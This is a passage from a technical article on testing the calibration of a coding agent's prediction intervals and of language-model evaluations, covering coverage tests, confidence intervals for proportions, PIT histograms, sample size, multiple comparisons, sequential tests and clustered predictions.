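Half of this, 2.66, is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. The agent's record is *e*^2.66, or about 14, times as probable if each interval has a 20% chance of missing as if it has a 10% chance. This comparison is biased towards 20%, because the evaluator took that figure from the same record. The statistic is therefore never negative, and it is zero only when the observed share of misses equals α. To allow for this, the evaluator compares the statistic with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. If the agent's claim is true, the probability of a value of at least 5.33 is about 0.02.

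The test is two-sided, since the statistic also grows when there are too few misses. Campbell (2005), in *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures*, notes that the statistic is undefined when there are no misses, because the formula then contains the logarithm of zero. MathWorks, a software company whose risk-management tools include the test, uses −2*n* · ln(1 − α) in that case. For 60 intervals without a miss, this gives 12.6, strong evidence that the intervals are too wide.

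Campbell also describes a simpler statistic, the difference between the observed and claimed shares of misses divided by its standard deviation under the hypothesis:

*z* = (0.2 − 0.1)/√(0.1 × 0.9/60) ≈ 2.58.

The normal approximation gives this a two-sided p-value of 0.010, compared with 0.021 for Kupiec's test and 0.029 for the doubled binomial probability. The p-values differ because the first two are approximations, which become more accurate as the sample grows. A computer can calculate the binomial probability for 60 predictions instantly, so there is little reason to approximate it.

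Under the rules that Campbell describes, regulators required a bank to hold more capital as the number of losses beyond its 1% value-at-risk rose from 5 to 9 in 250 trading days. An accurate model would average 2.5. At ten, regulators considered the model inaccurate and required immediate improvements. Campbell adds that the count alone does not show whether these losses come in streaks, which is also a fault in the model. Christoffersen designed a separate test for this in 1998.

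### A confidence interval for the true coverage

Rejecting the 90% claim does not reveal how far the agent's coverage falls short. To estimate that, the evaluator can put a confidence interval around the observed 80%. The Wilson interval works well for this. If *X* of *n* intervals contain the outcome and *p̂* = *X*/*n*, it is

(*X* + κ²/2)/(*n* + κ²) ± κ√*n*/(*n* + κ²) · √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*) + κ²/(4*n*)),

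where κ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. It consists of all the coverage rates that the *z* test would not reject at the 5% level. The Clopper-Pearson interval, also called the exact interval, uses binomial probabilities instead. Its lower end is the coverage rate at which 48 or more hits would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper end is the rate at which 48 or fewer would.

| Method | 95% confidence interval for the agent's coverage |
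|---|---|
| Textbook normal approximation | 69.9% to 90.1% |
| Wilson | 68.2% to 88.2% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 67.7% to 89.2% |

The textbook formula is *p̂* ± 1.96 · √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*). It is the only one of the three whose interval includes 90%, so an evaluator who relied on it would not reject the agent's claim. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) showed that this formula is unreliable even in fairly large samples. With 100 observations, its 95% intervals contain the true proportion 95.2% of the time if that proportion is 0.106, but only 91.1% if it is 0.107.

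Evaluations of language models have the same problem. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small evaluations in which they knew the model's true accuracy. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The normal approximation also gives an interval of zero width when a model gets every question right. If all 60 of the agent's intervals had contained the outcome, the normal interval for the agent's true coverage would be the single point 100%, while the Wilson interval would run from 94% to 100%.

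Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for small evaluations. Brown and colleagues also recommend Wilson for samples of up to 40, and find that it differs little from their other preferred methods for larger samples. The Clopper-Pearson interval suits cases where the confidence level must never fall below the stated 95%. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, notes that some regulators require exact intervals for this reason. These intervals are wider by roughly 1/*n*, according to Thulin's formula, or 1.7 percentage points for 60 predictions.

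The Wilson interval gives a user more information than the verdict does. The record is compatible with 88% coverage, where the agent would miss slightly more often than it claims, and with 68% coverage, where it would miss more than three times as often as it claims. A user who could tolerate 85% coverage therefore still doesn't know whether the agent is good enough.

A pass-or-fail verdict can also make a poorly tested agent look better than a well-tested one. If 9 of an agent's 10 intervals contain the outcome, it passes the test, but the Wilson interval for its coverage runs from 60% to 98%. If 8,900 of another agent's 10,000 intervals do, it clearly fails, although its coverage is almost certainly between 88% and 90%.

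A pass does not show that the intervals are informative either, so the evaluator still needs the interval score.

### Where the misses fall

An equal-tailed 90% interval should miss on each side 5% of the time. Suppose that 11 of the agent's 12 misses were tasks that took longer than the upper bound. If misses were equally likely on either side, the chance of a split at least this uneven would be the same as the chance of getting at least 11 heads or at least 11 tails in 12 tosses of a fair coin:

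2 × (12 + 1)/2¹² ≈ 0.006.

This is good evidence that the agent underestimates time. The calculation takes the 12 misses as given and uses only their direction, so it remains valid even though the agent misses too often overall. It requires that the evaluator asked for equal tails.

The evaluator can also test each bound separately. The upper bound is a 95% quantile, so about 3 of the 60 tasks should exceed it, but 11 did. An accurate forecaster would see 11 or more only about once in 6,000 tests. One task fell below the lower bound, which is consistent with the expected 3. The agent should therefore raise its upper bounds but has no evidence that it needs to change its lower ones. Anyone who used the upper bounds as deadlines would have missed 18% of them instead of 5%.

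Checking the direction of the misses can expose a fault even when overall coverage is correct. If the agent had missed exactly 6 times, always because the task ran longer than the interval's upper limit, it would have passed the coverage test with 90% coverage. But if misses were equally likely in either direction, the probability of all 6 falling on the same side would be only 0.03.

### Several levels and whole distributions

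Correct coverage at one level does not guarantee it at another. An agent's 90% intervals might contain 54 of 60 outcomes, as claimed, while its 50% intervals contain only 20. An accurate forecaster would get 20 or fewer hits at the 50% level less than 1% of the time. *QuantSightBench* tested language models' intervals at the 80%, 90% and 95% levels and found coverage below the nominal level at all three.

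Testing each level separately can count the same outcome more than once, because an outcome outside the 90% interval is also outside the 50% interval. Pearson's chi-squared test counts each outcome once, in one of the bins bounded by the stated quantiles. The table shows one way the agent's 60 times could have fallen among the five quantiles it might state.

| Where the time fell | Expected number | Observed number |
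|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% quantile | 3 | 1 |
| 5% to 25% | 12 | 6 |
| 25% to 50% | 15 | 10 |
| 50% to 75% | 15 | 14 |
| 75% to 95% | 12 | 18 |
| Above the 95% quantile | 3 | 11 |

For each row, the evaluator squares the difference between the observed and expected numbers and divides by the expected number. The sum is

*Q* = 1.3 + 3 + 1.7 + 0.1 + 3 + 21.3 = 30.4.

With six rows, the evaluator compares this total with a chi-squared distribution with five degrees of freedom, which gives a p-value of about 0.00001. The exact figure is unreliable because the chi-squared approximation is poor when expected numbers are as small as 3. Simulating many accurate forecasters would give a better p-value. Most of the total comes from the last row, but the other rows show that the underestimation isn't limited to extreme cases. Only 17 tasks took less than the agent's median, when 30 would be expected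 if the medians were accurate.

Campbell points out that testing more levels can reveal faults that a single level would miss, but it can also reject a forecaster for errors at levels that no user needs. The evaluator can avoid such rejections by merging rows. For example, someone who cares only about deadlines could combine everything below the 75% quantile.

#### The probability integral transform

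If the agent states a full distribution, the evaluator can test all coverage levels at once. The probability integral transform, or PIT, is *F*(*y*), the forecast probability of an outcome no greater than the actual outcome *y*. For the earlier forecast with a median of 20 minutes and a central 90% interval of 10 to 40, a task that takes 25 minutes has a PIT value of 0.70, and one that takes 50 minutes has a PIT value of 0.985.

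If the forecasts are correct, PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For example, a value is at most 0.3 exactly when the outcome is at or below the 30% quantile, which should happen 30% of the time, and the same reasoning applies at every other level. A central 90% interval contains the outcome when the PIT value is between 0.05 and 0.95, so the PIT values also give the coverage of every central interval.

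Evaluators usually plot the values as a histogram, whose shape suggests what is wrong.

| Shape | Usual explanation |
|---|---|
| Flat | The stated quantiles are right on average. |
| High at both ends | The distributions are too narrow. |
| High in the middle | The distributions are too wide. |
| Rising from left to right | The forecasts are too low. |
| Falling from left to right | The forecasts are too high. |

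Stating the wrong spread can greatly change how often PIT values fall in the tails. If outcomes are normal and the forecaster states half the true standard deviation, 41% of PIT values fall below 0.05 or above 0.95, instead of the expected 10%. If the forecaster states twice the true standard deviation, only 0.1% do.

The same histogram shape can have different causes. A histogram can be high at both ends because the forecasts are far too high for some tasks and far too low for others, even if their spread is right. Errors can also cancel and leave the histogram flat, as they nearly did for the forecaster in the earlier simulation who picked among three faulty distributions.

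With 60 predictions and ten bars, each bar should contain 6 values on average, but an accurate forecaster will often have bars as low as 2 or as high as 10 by chance. Using fewer bars makes the shape easier to judge.

For counts and other outcomes where single values have positive probability, the evaluator has to spread each value's probability over a range of PIT values. Suppose the agent's forecast gives a 4% chance that a task will reach the three-hour limit and be recorded as 180 minutes. If it does, the evaluator draws its PIT value at random between 0.96 and 1. Without this step, even correct forecasts would produce a spike at 1.

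### Marginal and conditional coverage

A coverage test checks the hypothesis that every interval has a 10% chance of missing, but it uses only the total number of misses. An agent can therefore pass even if its intervals miss too rarely on some tasks and too often on others. Statisticians distinguish marginal coverage, the share of all outcomes that fall inside their intervals, from conditional coverage, the share among cases with a particular feature.

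Suppose an agent's intervals contain the actual time for 198 of 200 easy tasks and 63 of 90 hard ones. Its marginal coverage is 261 out of 290, or 90%, but its conditional coverage is 99% for easy tasks and 70% for hard ones. A developer who uses the agent only for hard tasks will see misses at three times the nominal rate. Marginal coverage also depends on the mix of tasks. If half of the next batch is hard, it will fall to 84.5% even though the agent has not changed.

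Lee (2026), in *Confidence as Forecast*, uses proper scoring to consider what probability to give the event "this interval contains the true value." If nothing distinguishes one interval from another, the nominal level has the lowest expected loss under any strictly proper score. If coverage varies with a visible feature, such as the interval's width, a probability that uses this feature has a lower expected loss. Lee's argument concerns confidence intervals for fixed quantities, but it applies equally to the agent's predictions. Giving all 290 intervals a 90% chance of containing the outcome produces an average Brier loss of 0.090. Giving 99% to those for easy tasks and 70% to those for hard tasks lowers it to 0.072.

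#### Testing groups chosen in advance

To test conditional coverage, the evaluator defines groups before seeing the outcomes, using only information available when the agent made its predictions, such as task type, programming language, interval width or the agent's own time estimate. The evaluator then applies the binomial test and calculates a Wilson interval within each group.

Suppose the agent's median estimate was above 30 minutes for 20 of its 60 tasks, and 8 of its 12 misses were among those 20.

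| Agent's median estimate | Tasks | Misses | Observed coverage | Wilson interval | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes or less | 40 | 4 | 90% | 77% to 96% | 0.58 |
| Over 30 minutes | 20 | 8 | 60% | 39% to 78% | 0.0004 |

Testing several groups increases the risk of a false alarm. If an accurate forecaster faces ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the chance of at least one rejection is 40%. A simple correction divides the 5% by the number of groups, which gives a threshold of 2.5% for two groups. The result for the longer tasks easily passes that threshold.

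The agent could fail in one group and pass in the other even if its coverage were the same in both. To check for a difference directly, the evaluator can calculate the probability that at least 8 of the 12 misses would be among the 20 longer tasks if the misses were distributed at random over all 60. This probability is about 1%, which is fairly strong evidence that coverage differs.

A tester can group intervals by what the model did while answering, as long as the grouping doesn't depend on the outcome. *QuantSightBench* let models search a collection of news articles before answering. Coverage was about 86% when a model searched once and 65% when it searched five times. *QuantSightBench* attributes the decline to harder questions needing more searches, not to searching itself. Whatever the cause, users can check the number of searches before they rely on an interval.

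### Why groups must not depend on the outcome

Even a perfect forecaster would fail a coverage check restricted to tasks that turned out to be long. Suppose every task has a 5% chance of taking less than 10 minutes and a 5% chance of taking more than 40, and the agent correctly states a 90% interval of 10 to 40 minutes each time. Its coverage is 90% across all tasks but zero among those that took more than 40 minutes.

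The problem remains when forecasts vary. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) analyses a simulation in which each case has its own expected value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/3. The outcome varies around that value with variance 2/3. An ideal forecaster knows the expected value, so its 90% intervals extend 1.34 on either side of it and contain 90% of all outcomes. But the paper's formulas imply that these intervals contain 99.6% of outcomes equal to 0 and only 51% of outcomes equal to 2.

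This happens because high outcomes are partly due to upward surprises. In cases where the outcome was 2, the expected value averaged only 0.67. Choosing cases with high outcomes therefore selects those in which the forecaster was unlucky.

Such a selection can also reward a bad forecaster. If the public judges forecasters only after disasters, for example, always predicting a disaster becomes a good strategy. Lerch and colleagues include a forecaster that always predicts 2.5 more than the ideal forecaster. Its mean absolute error over all cases is 2.51, compared with 0.64 for the ideal forecaster. Among the highest 5% of outcomes, however, its error is 1.16, compared with 1.35 for the ideal forecaster.

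*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping cases by the prediction instead. For the agent, this means comparing tasks it expected to be long with tasks it expected to be short, as in the table above. Ideal forecasts have the right coverage in every group, apart from random variation.

*QuantSightBench* groups questions by the true value. Most models' intervals contained more than 80% of true values between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of those above 100,000. *QuantSightBench* concludes that models have trouble with large scales. Part of the decline could come from the grouping, since questions with very large answers include some whose answers were unexpectedly large. This effect is probably small if the wording of a question usually makes the rough size of its answer clear, because the groups span several orders of magnitude. Grouping the questions by the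 midpoint of each model's interval would show how much of the decline remains.

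## How many predictions a test needs

The agent's group of longer tasks has 20 intervals, which is enough to detect only a severe fault. At the 90% level, an accurate forecaster misses 2 of 20 on average, but by chance it misses 4 or more 13% of the time and none 12% of the time. Observed coverage of 80% or 100% in a sample this small is therefore weak evidence against the claimed 90%.

Suppose the evaluator rejects the 90% claim if there are 5 or more misses. This rule wrongly rejects an accurate forecaster only 4% of the time, but it fails to detect most moderate faults. A test's power is the chance that it rejects a false claim. The table gives the power of the one-sided binomial test for three sample sizes.

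| Intervals | Misses needed to reject | False alarms | Power if true coverage is 85% | Power if it is 80% | Power if it is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 4.3% | 17% | 37% | 76% |
| 60 | 11 | 3.4% | 28% | 68% | 99% |
| 100 | 16 | 4.0% | 43% | 87% | Over 99% |

The agent's 12 misses in 60 tasks were enough to reject its claim. But if its true coverage is 80%, a test on another 60 tasks would fail to reject the claim about one time in three.

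### Choosing a sample size

An evaluator can work out the necessary sample before collecting any predictions. Let α be the share of misses that the forecaster claims and *b* the true share. Over *n* independent predictions, the observed share has a standard deviation of √(α(1 − α)/*n*) if the claim is true and √(*b*(1 − *b*)/*n*) if it is not. A two-sided 5% test rejects when the observed share is more than 1.96 of the first standard deviations from α. For 80% power, *b* must lie 0.84 of the second standard deviations beyond that threshold. Setting the distance between α and *b* equal to the sum of these two lengths and solving for *n* gives

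*n* = [1.96 · √(α(1 − α)) + 0.84 · √(*b*(1 − *b*))]² / (*b* − α)².

| Nominal level | True coverage | Predictions needed (about) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 24 |
| 90% | 80% | 86 |
| 90% | 85% | 316 |
| 90% | 88% | 1,860 |
| 95% | 90% | 185 |
| 99% | 98% | 980 |

Detecting a shortfall of 5 points instead of 10 takes nearly four times as many predictions. The formula relies on a normal approximation, so it is only a guide when the expected number of misses is small. Correlated predictions carry less information than independent ones, so the evaluator needs more of them.

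Testing intervals at the 99% level takes far more predictions than testing at lower levels because most of the evidence comes from misses, which are rare at 99%. To detect that misses are twice as frequent as claimed, an evaluator needs about 86 predictions at the 90% level, 185 at the 95% level and 980 at the 99% level. In each case, an accurate forecaster would have 9 or 10 misses on average. With only 60 intervals at the 99% level, an accurate forecaster has a 55% chance of no misses, and a forecaster that misses twice as often as it claims has a 30% chance.

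A perfect record is also weaker evidence for 99% intervals than for 90% intervals. It takes 299 hits in a row to show at the 5% significance level that coverage is above 99%, compared with 29 to show that it is above 90%. A few predictions can still reveal a gross failure, since a well-calibrated forecaster misses two or more of ten 99% intervals only 0.4% of the time.

### Where the normal approximation fails

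The normal approximation is good enough for planning a sample, but it can badly understate the uncertainty in a small set of results. To measure by how much, Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 values for a model's true accuracy uniformly between 0 and 1. For each value, they generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They then computed confidence intervals for all 80,000 sets and counted how often each method's intervals contained the true accuracy.

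Nominal 95% intervals from the normal approximation covered the true accuracy 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. Much of this drop comes from sets where the model gets every question right or every question wrong, because the interval then has zero width and misses the true accuracy. In this design every number of correct answers is equally likely, so such results occur half the time with 3 questions. Coverage therefore cannot exceed 50% with 3 questions, 82% with 10 or 94% with 30.

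Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the observed results, also fell short of the nominal coverage level. Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to it at every sample size, so Bowyer and colleagues recommend them. They do not give a sample size above which the normal approximation is safe, because the threshold depends on the case and the better methods are just as easy to use.

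One objection is that the Bayesian method assumed the same even spread of accuracies that generated the data. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the simulation with true accuracies concentrated around particular values. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide in small samples, but this problem shrank fairly quickly as the samples grew.

Later studies found larger failures of the normal approximation when the true proportion is near 0 or 1, and in coverage tests the proportion is usually high. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that with fewer than 50 cases, nominal 95% intervals sometimes had coverage of only about 60%. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) examined agents that operate computers, whose success rates are mostly very high or very low. With three runs per configuration, normal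 intervals contained the true rate 25% of the time, while Wilson intervals did so about 95% of the time.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also recommends Wilson intervals for a single pass rate and advises against the bootstrap below 100 cases. But Arawjo disagrees with Bowyer and colleagues about how to compare two models on the same pass-or-fail questions. Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method did worse than an older formula by Bonett and Price on false alarms and on coverage in the least favourable scenario. They disagree partly because Bowyer and colleagues judged methods by coverage averaged over many possible accuracies. An evaluator who doesn't know which scenario applies has good reason to consider worst-case coverage.

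The right interval also depends on whether the evaluator wants to know about these particular tasks or about future ones. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) gives the extreme case of a benchmark on which a model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. The model would score exactly 50% on every run, so there is no uncertainty about its average on this benchmark, but its average on new problems is still uncertain. A user who wants to rely on the agent's future intervals needs the interval for future tasks.

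### A Bayesian estimate of coverage

A Bayesian analysis gives probabilities for the true coverage itself. It starts from a prior, a distribution over the possible coverage rates before the test, and updates it with the results. If every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely beforehand, the updated distribution, or posterior, is

Beta(1 + hits, 1 + misses).

The agent's 48 hits and 12 misses give a Beta(49, 13) posterior, which has a mean of 49/62, or 79%. Its central 95% runs from 68.2% to 88.1%, almost the same as the Wilson interval. Unlike a confidence interval, the posterior also gives the probability that the agent's coverage is at least a chosen level. Given this prior, that probability is about 0.7% for 90% coverage and about 12% for 85%. A user who would accept 85% coverage can use the 12% when deciding whether to rely on the agent.

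The prior affects the estimate more in small samples. Suppose an evaluator has good reason to trust the agent and starts from Beta(18, 2), which has a mean of 90%. After 16 hits in 20 intervals, the posterior mean is 85%, compared with 77% under the uniform prior. After 48 hits in 60 intervals, the posterior means are 82.5% and 79%. An evaluator should choose the prior before seeing the results and report how much a different prior would change the answer.

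### Small samples inflate calibration error

Small samples also make stated probabilities look worse calibrated than they are. To compute the usual measure, expected calibration error, researchers sort predictions into bins by stated probability. They take the absolute difference between the average stated probability and the observed frequency in each bin, then average these differences, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. Random variation makes this error positive on average even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster, as it does for the calibration part of the Brier score.

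For a calibrated forecaster whose probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected score with *B* bins and *n* predictions is about

0.31 · √(*B*/*n*).

Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will usually have a measured expected calibration error above zero, because the outcomes in each bin vary by chance. If the forecaster's probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and grouped into ten bins, the error averages about 0.14 for 50 predictions, 0.10 for 100 and 0.03 for 1,000. A score of 0.14 from 50 such predictions is therefore no evidence of miscalibration. Using more bins raises this chance error.

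Too few bins cause the opposite error, because overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin can cancel out. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) analyses the two effects separately, as a statistical bias from limited data and a binning bias from grouping predictions.

The inflation can affect which method is chosen to correct a model's probabilities. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) found in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* that it was most severe for perfectly calibrated models. They also used calibration error to choose among three correction methods for each of ten image classifiers. The standard measure, with 15 bins of equal width, led to the same choice as their best estimate of the true error for only 3 of the 10. An alternative measure did so for 7. It puts equal numbers of predictions in each bin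 and uses as many bins as possible while the observed frequency still rises from each bin to the next.

Comparing two models' calibration errors on the same number of questions does not remove the problem. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) shows that for models with at least 50% accuracy, the bias in squared calibration error shrinks as accuracy rises. The more accurate of two equally calibrated models can therefore look better calibrated.

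For squared calibration error, an evaluator can subtract an estimate of the part due to chance. In a bin with *n* outcomes and observed frequency *o*, that estimate is *o*(1 − *o*)/(*n* − 1). The agent's 60 forecasts of 90% form one bin with a squared error of 0.04, and the correction is 0.7 × 0.3/59 = 0.0036, which leaves 0.0364. *V-ECE* (2026) instead estimates the pattern of miscalibration on one part of the data and measures the error on another, so chance patterns in the first part do not inflate the result.

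A simulation can also show how large the calibration error would be by chance. The evaluator treats the forecaster's stated probabilities as true, draws outcomes from them thousands of times and computes the calibration error each time. The observed error is evidence of miscalibration only if it exceeds nearly all the simulated errors.

### Comparing two models

To compare two models, the evaluator should score both on the same questions and, as Lindgren recommends, analyse the difference between their losses on each question.

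Pairing makes the comparison between the agent and a rival that always says 70% much more precise. When a task passes, the agent's Brier loss is 0.08 lower than the rival's (0.01 against 0.09). When a task fails, it is 0.32 higher (0.81 against 0.49). Over 42 passes and 18 failures, the average difference is 0.04 in the rival's favour, with a standard error of 0.024. If the evaluator had treated the two sets of losses as independent, the standard error would have been 0.053, and matching the paired analysis's precision would have taken about five times as many tasks.

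Even so, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.007 to 0.087, so the evaluator cannot rule out that the agent's forecasts are as good as the rival's. This is consistent with the earlier calculation that the record is 10,000 times as probable on the rival's figure, because that calculation compared only pass rates of exactly 90% and exactly 70%. The two forecasts have equal expected Brier losses if the true pass rate is 80%, and 42 passes in 60 tasks are not quite enough to rule that out.

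To detect an average difference δ with 80% power in a two-sided 5% test, the evaluator needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² · *s*²/δ²

questions, where *s* is the standard deviation of the paired differences. If *s* is 0.2, detecting a Brier difference of 0.01 takes about 3,100 questions, while a difference of 0.05 takes about 125. A pilot can provide an estimate of *s*.

A few large differences can dominate the average, especially with interval scores. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes a test that does not assume a normal distribution. The test repeatedly flips the signs of the paired differences at random, as if the models' labels were interchangeable on every question, and counts how often the resulting average is at least as far from zero as the observed one.

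When an outcome has only two values, such as whether an interval contained the truth, tasks on which both agents got the same result give no evidence about which agent is better. Suppose a second agent's intervals contain the truth on 55 of the same 60 tasks. Ten tasks are hits only for the second agent and three only for the first. McNemar's test computes the probability that 13 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 10 to 3. That probability is 9%, so the evidence for a difference in coverage is weak. The Bonett-Price interval that Arawjo recommends also includes zero, putting the second agent's advantage between −0.6 and 23.2 percentage points.

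### Many models and many levels

Comparing many models raises the risk of a false alarm, just as testing many groups of tasks does. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Testing all six pairs at the 5% level produced at least one false alarm in 19% of simulations. The rate would have been 26% if the tests were independent, but they overlap because each model appears in three pairs. The correction used earlier for groups of tasks, called the Bonferroni correction, reduced the rate to 4%.

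Holm's method gives the same protection with more power. It compares the smallest of *k* p-values with 5%/*k*, the next smallest with 5%/(*k* − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Benjamini and Hochberg's less strict method limits the expected share of false claims among the differences the evaluator reports, which suits a first search through many models.

These corrections can change which differences on a leaderboard are significant. Mandujano Reyes compared six open models on 1,497 questions, where accuracy ranged from 24% to 29%. Of the 15 pairs of models, 5 differed significantly before correction and 3 afterwards. Chandrahas reanalysed published scores of nine models on 14,042 questions and found that 3 of the 8 gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after correction. Only total scores were public, so Chandrahas could not use a paired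 test, which might have found some of those gaps significant.

The same problem arises when an evaluator tests one model's intervals at the 50%, 80%, 90% and 95% levels. The evaluator can choose one level in advance as the main test and treat the others as exploratory, or correct for running four tests.

Picking the best of many models is a less obvious form of multiple testing. Suppose ten models all have a true coverage of 80%, and an evaluator tests each on a separate set of 20 intervals. There is about a 90% chance that at least one model will have observed coverage of 90% or more. The evaluator should retest the winner on new tasks before reporting its coverage.

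### Checking results as they arrive

The false-alarm rate rises if an evaluator tests repeatedly as results come in and stops at the first significant result. If the evaluator tests at the 5% significance level after each of five equal batches, the chance of wrongly rejecting an accurate forecaster is about 14%. With ten batches it is about 19%, and it approaches 100% if the evaluator keeps testing indefinitely.

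A sequential test allows any number of looks. The evaluator starts with an evidence value of 1, multiplies it by 2 after each miss and by 8/9 after each hit, and rejects the 90% claim if the value ever reaches 20. The factors are likelihood ratios. A miss is twice as probable if coverage is 80% as if it is 90%, and a hit is 8/9 as probable. If the claim is true, the average factor is

0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1.

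The value therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 unit and plays fair games. No stopping rule can raise the gambler's expected money above 1, so the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. If it were higher, stopping at 20 would bring the expected money above 1. The false-alarm rate is therefore at most 5%, however often the evaluator checks. This bound is called Ville's inequality, and *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021) uses it to build tests for several kinds of forecast.

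The value for the agent's record ends at 2¹² × (8/9)⁴⁸, or about 14, so the sequential test does not reject. The binomial test rejected on the same data. The sequential test needs stronger evidence because it lets the evaluator stop at any time. The order of the results also matters. If the last three tasks were all hits, the value was above 20 after task 57, and the evaluator could have rejected then.

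If true coverage is 80%, the value takes roughly 70 predictions on average to reach 20. But if true coverage is above about 85.5%, hits shrink the value faster than misses raise it, and the test may never reject. *Bet on Features* (2026) describes a more flexible version for quantile forecasts. Applied to intervals, this version multiplies the value by 1 + λ(1 − α) after a miss and by 1 − λα after a hit. Setting λ = 10/9 gives the factors 2 and 8/9, but the evaluator can choose a new λ before each outcome, based on earlier results.

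The simple product is valid only if each prediction has a 10% chance of missing given all the earlier outcomes. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) points out that this can fail when a forecaster makes new predictions before the old ones resolve, as the coding agent does when it states five intervals at the start of each session. If misses in a session are correlated, one miss raises the chance of the next, even if the agent's overall coverage is correct. The evaluator can instead average the five factors in each session and multiply only the averages. This is valid whatever the correlation within sessions, provided that each interval has a 10% chance of missing given the results of earlier sessions. However, the test is much weaker, since the agent's 12 misses could then produce a final value of at most 3.5.

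### Reporting a test that does not reject

A test that fails to reject the 90% claim does not show that the claim is true. If 18 of 20 intervals contain the outcome, a good report would be: "The intervals contained 18 of 20 outcomes. This is consistent with the claimed 90% coverage, but also with coverage from 70% to 97%. A test of this size would detect a true coverage of 80% only 37% of the time." It would be wrong to write that the intervals "are well calibrated" or that the test "confirmed" their coverage.

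Likewise, when comparing the agent with its rival, the evaluator should report that their Brier difference is probably between −0.007 and 0.087, rather than that the two forecast equally well.

An evaluator who wants positive evidence of good coverage has to reverse the test by choosing the lowest acceptable coverage in advance, such as 85%, and testing the hypothesis that true coverage is no higher. An agent with a true coverage of 90% needs about 280 predictions to have an 80% chance of passing this test at the one-sided 5% level.

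## When predictions share a session, a question or an event

The test that rejected the agent's 90% claim treated its 60 tasks as independent. If misses cluster, an evaluator who uses it will reject too many accurate forecasters and report confidence intervals that are too narrow.

### Where correlation comes from

The five tasks in one of the agent's sessions are done under the same conditions. A slow test server delays all of them, and if the agent starts with a wrong idea of its own speed, all five estimates are affected. The agent also writes its predictions one after another in the same context, so each estimate is part of the input for the later ones.

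*Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (Harshavardhan, 2026) tested whether a model's stated confidence shifts as it builds on its own earlier answers. The study asked three models 15 questions each and followed every answer with four neutral requests, such as to elaborate or explain the reasoning. As a control, it asked the same questions five times in fresh conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.6's average confidence fell by 3.2 percentage points between the first and fifth turns, compared with 0.4 in the control. Nearly all of this drop came from the five open-ended questions, where confidence fell by 9.4 points. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no significant change. No model's confidence changed on factual questions, where it was already close to 100%.

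This is weak evidence of drift. Each model answered only five open-ended questions. According to the paper, the prompt asking about confidence appeared only once per question, so it is unclear how the study measured confidence at both the first and the fifth turn. The calibration results are even harder to trust. In the control, Gemini's calibration error fell from 0.327 to 0.005 between the first and second repetitions, even though each was a fresh conversation and the model could not have learned anything in between. A fault in the scoring seems more likely than a real improvement. Evaluators can check for drift with little extra work by recording each prediction's position in the session and comparing early predictions with late ones.

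Repeated samples of one question are correlated because they share its difficulty, its outcome and any false belief the model has about it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of a score into variation between questions and random variation between answers to the same question. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. The variance between questions is then 1/12, and the variance between answers to one question averages 1/6. With *K* answers to each of *n* questions, the variance of the average score is

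(1/12 + 1/(6*K*)) / *n*.

Collecting two answers per question instead of one reduces the variance by a third, and collecting four reduces it by half. Extra answers can't reduce it by more than two thirds, because the variation between questions remains. Using more questions reduces both that variation and the variation between answers to the same question. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier analysis in which going from 1 to 20 repeats raised a measure of reliability only from 0.347 to 0.365.

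Different questions can also be correlated when their answers depend on the same event. Many questions asked in September 2024 about US policy in 2025 depended on who would win the presidential election in November. A forecaster who was wrong about the winner was likely to be wrong about many of these questions. Such a cluster can include predictions from different sessions and models, because the outcomes all depend on the same election.

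### Intraclass correlation and effective sample size

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the correlation between two results from the same cluster. It is 0 when knowing the result of one task does not help predict the others in its session, and 1 when all five tasks in a session always have the same result. With a miss rate of 20% and ρ = 0.3, a task has a 44% chance of missing if another given task in its session missed, and a 14% chance if that task did not.

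To see how correlation affects the total number of misses, let *v* be the variance of a single result, coded 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. A session of *m* tasks has *m* variances of *v* and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances of ρ*v*, so the variance of its number of misses is

*mv* + *m*(*m* − 1)ρ*v* = *mv* · [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

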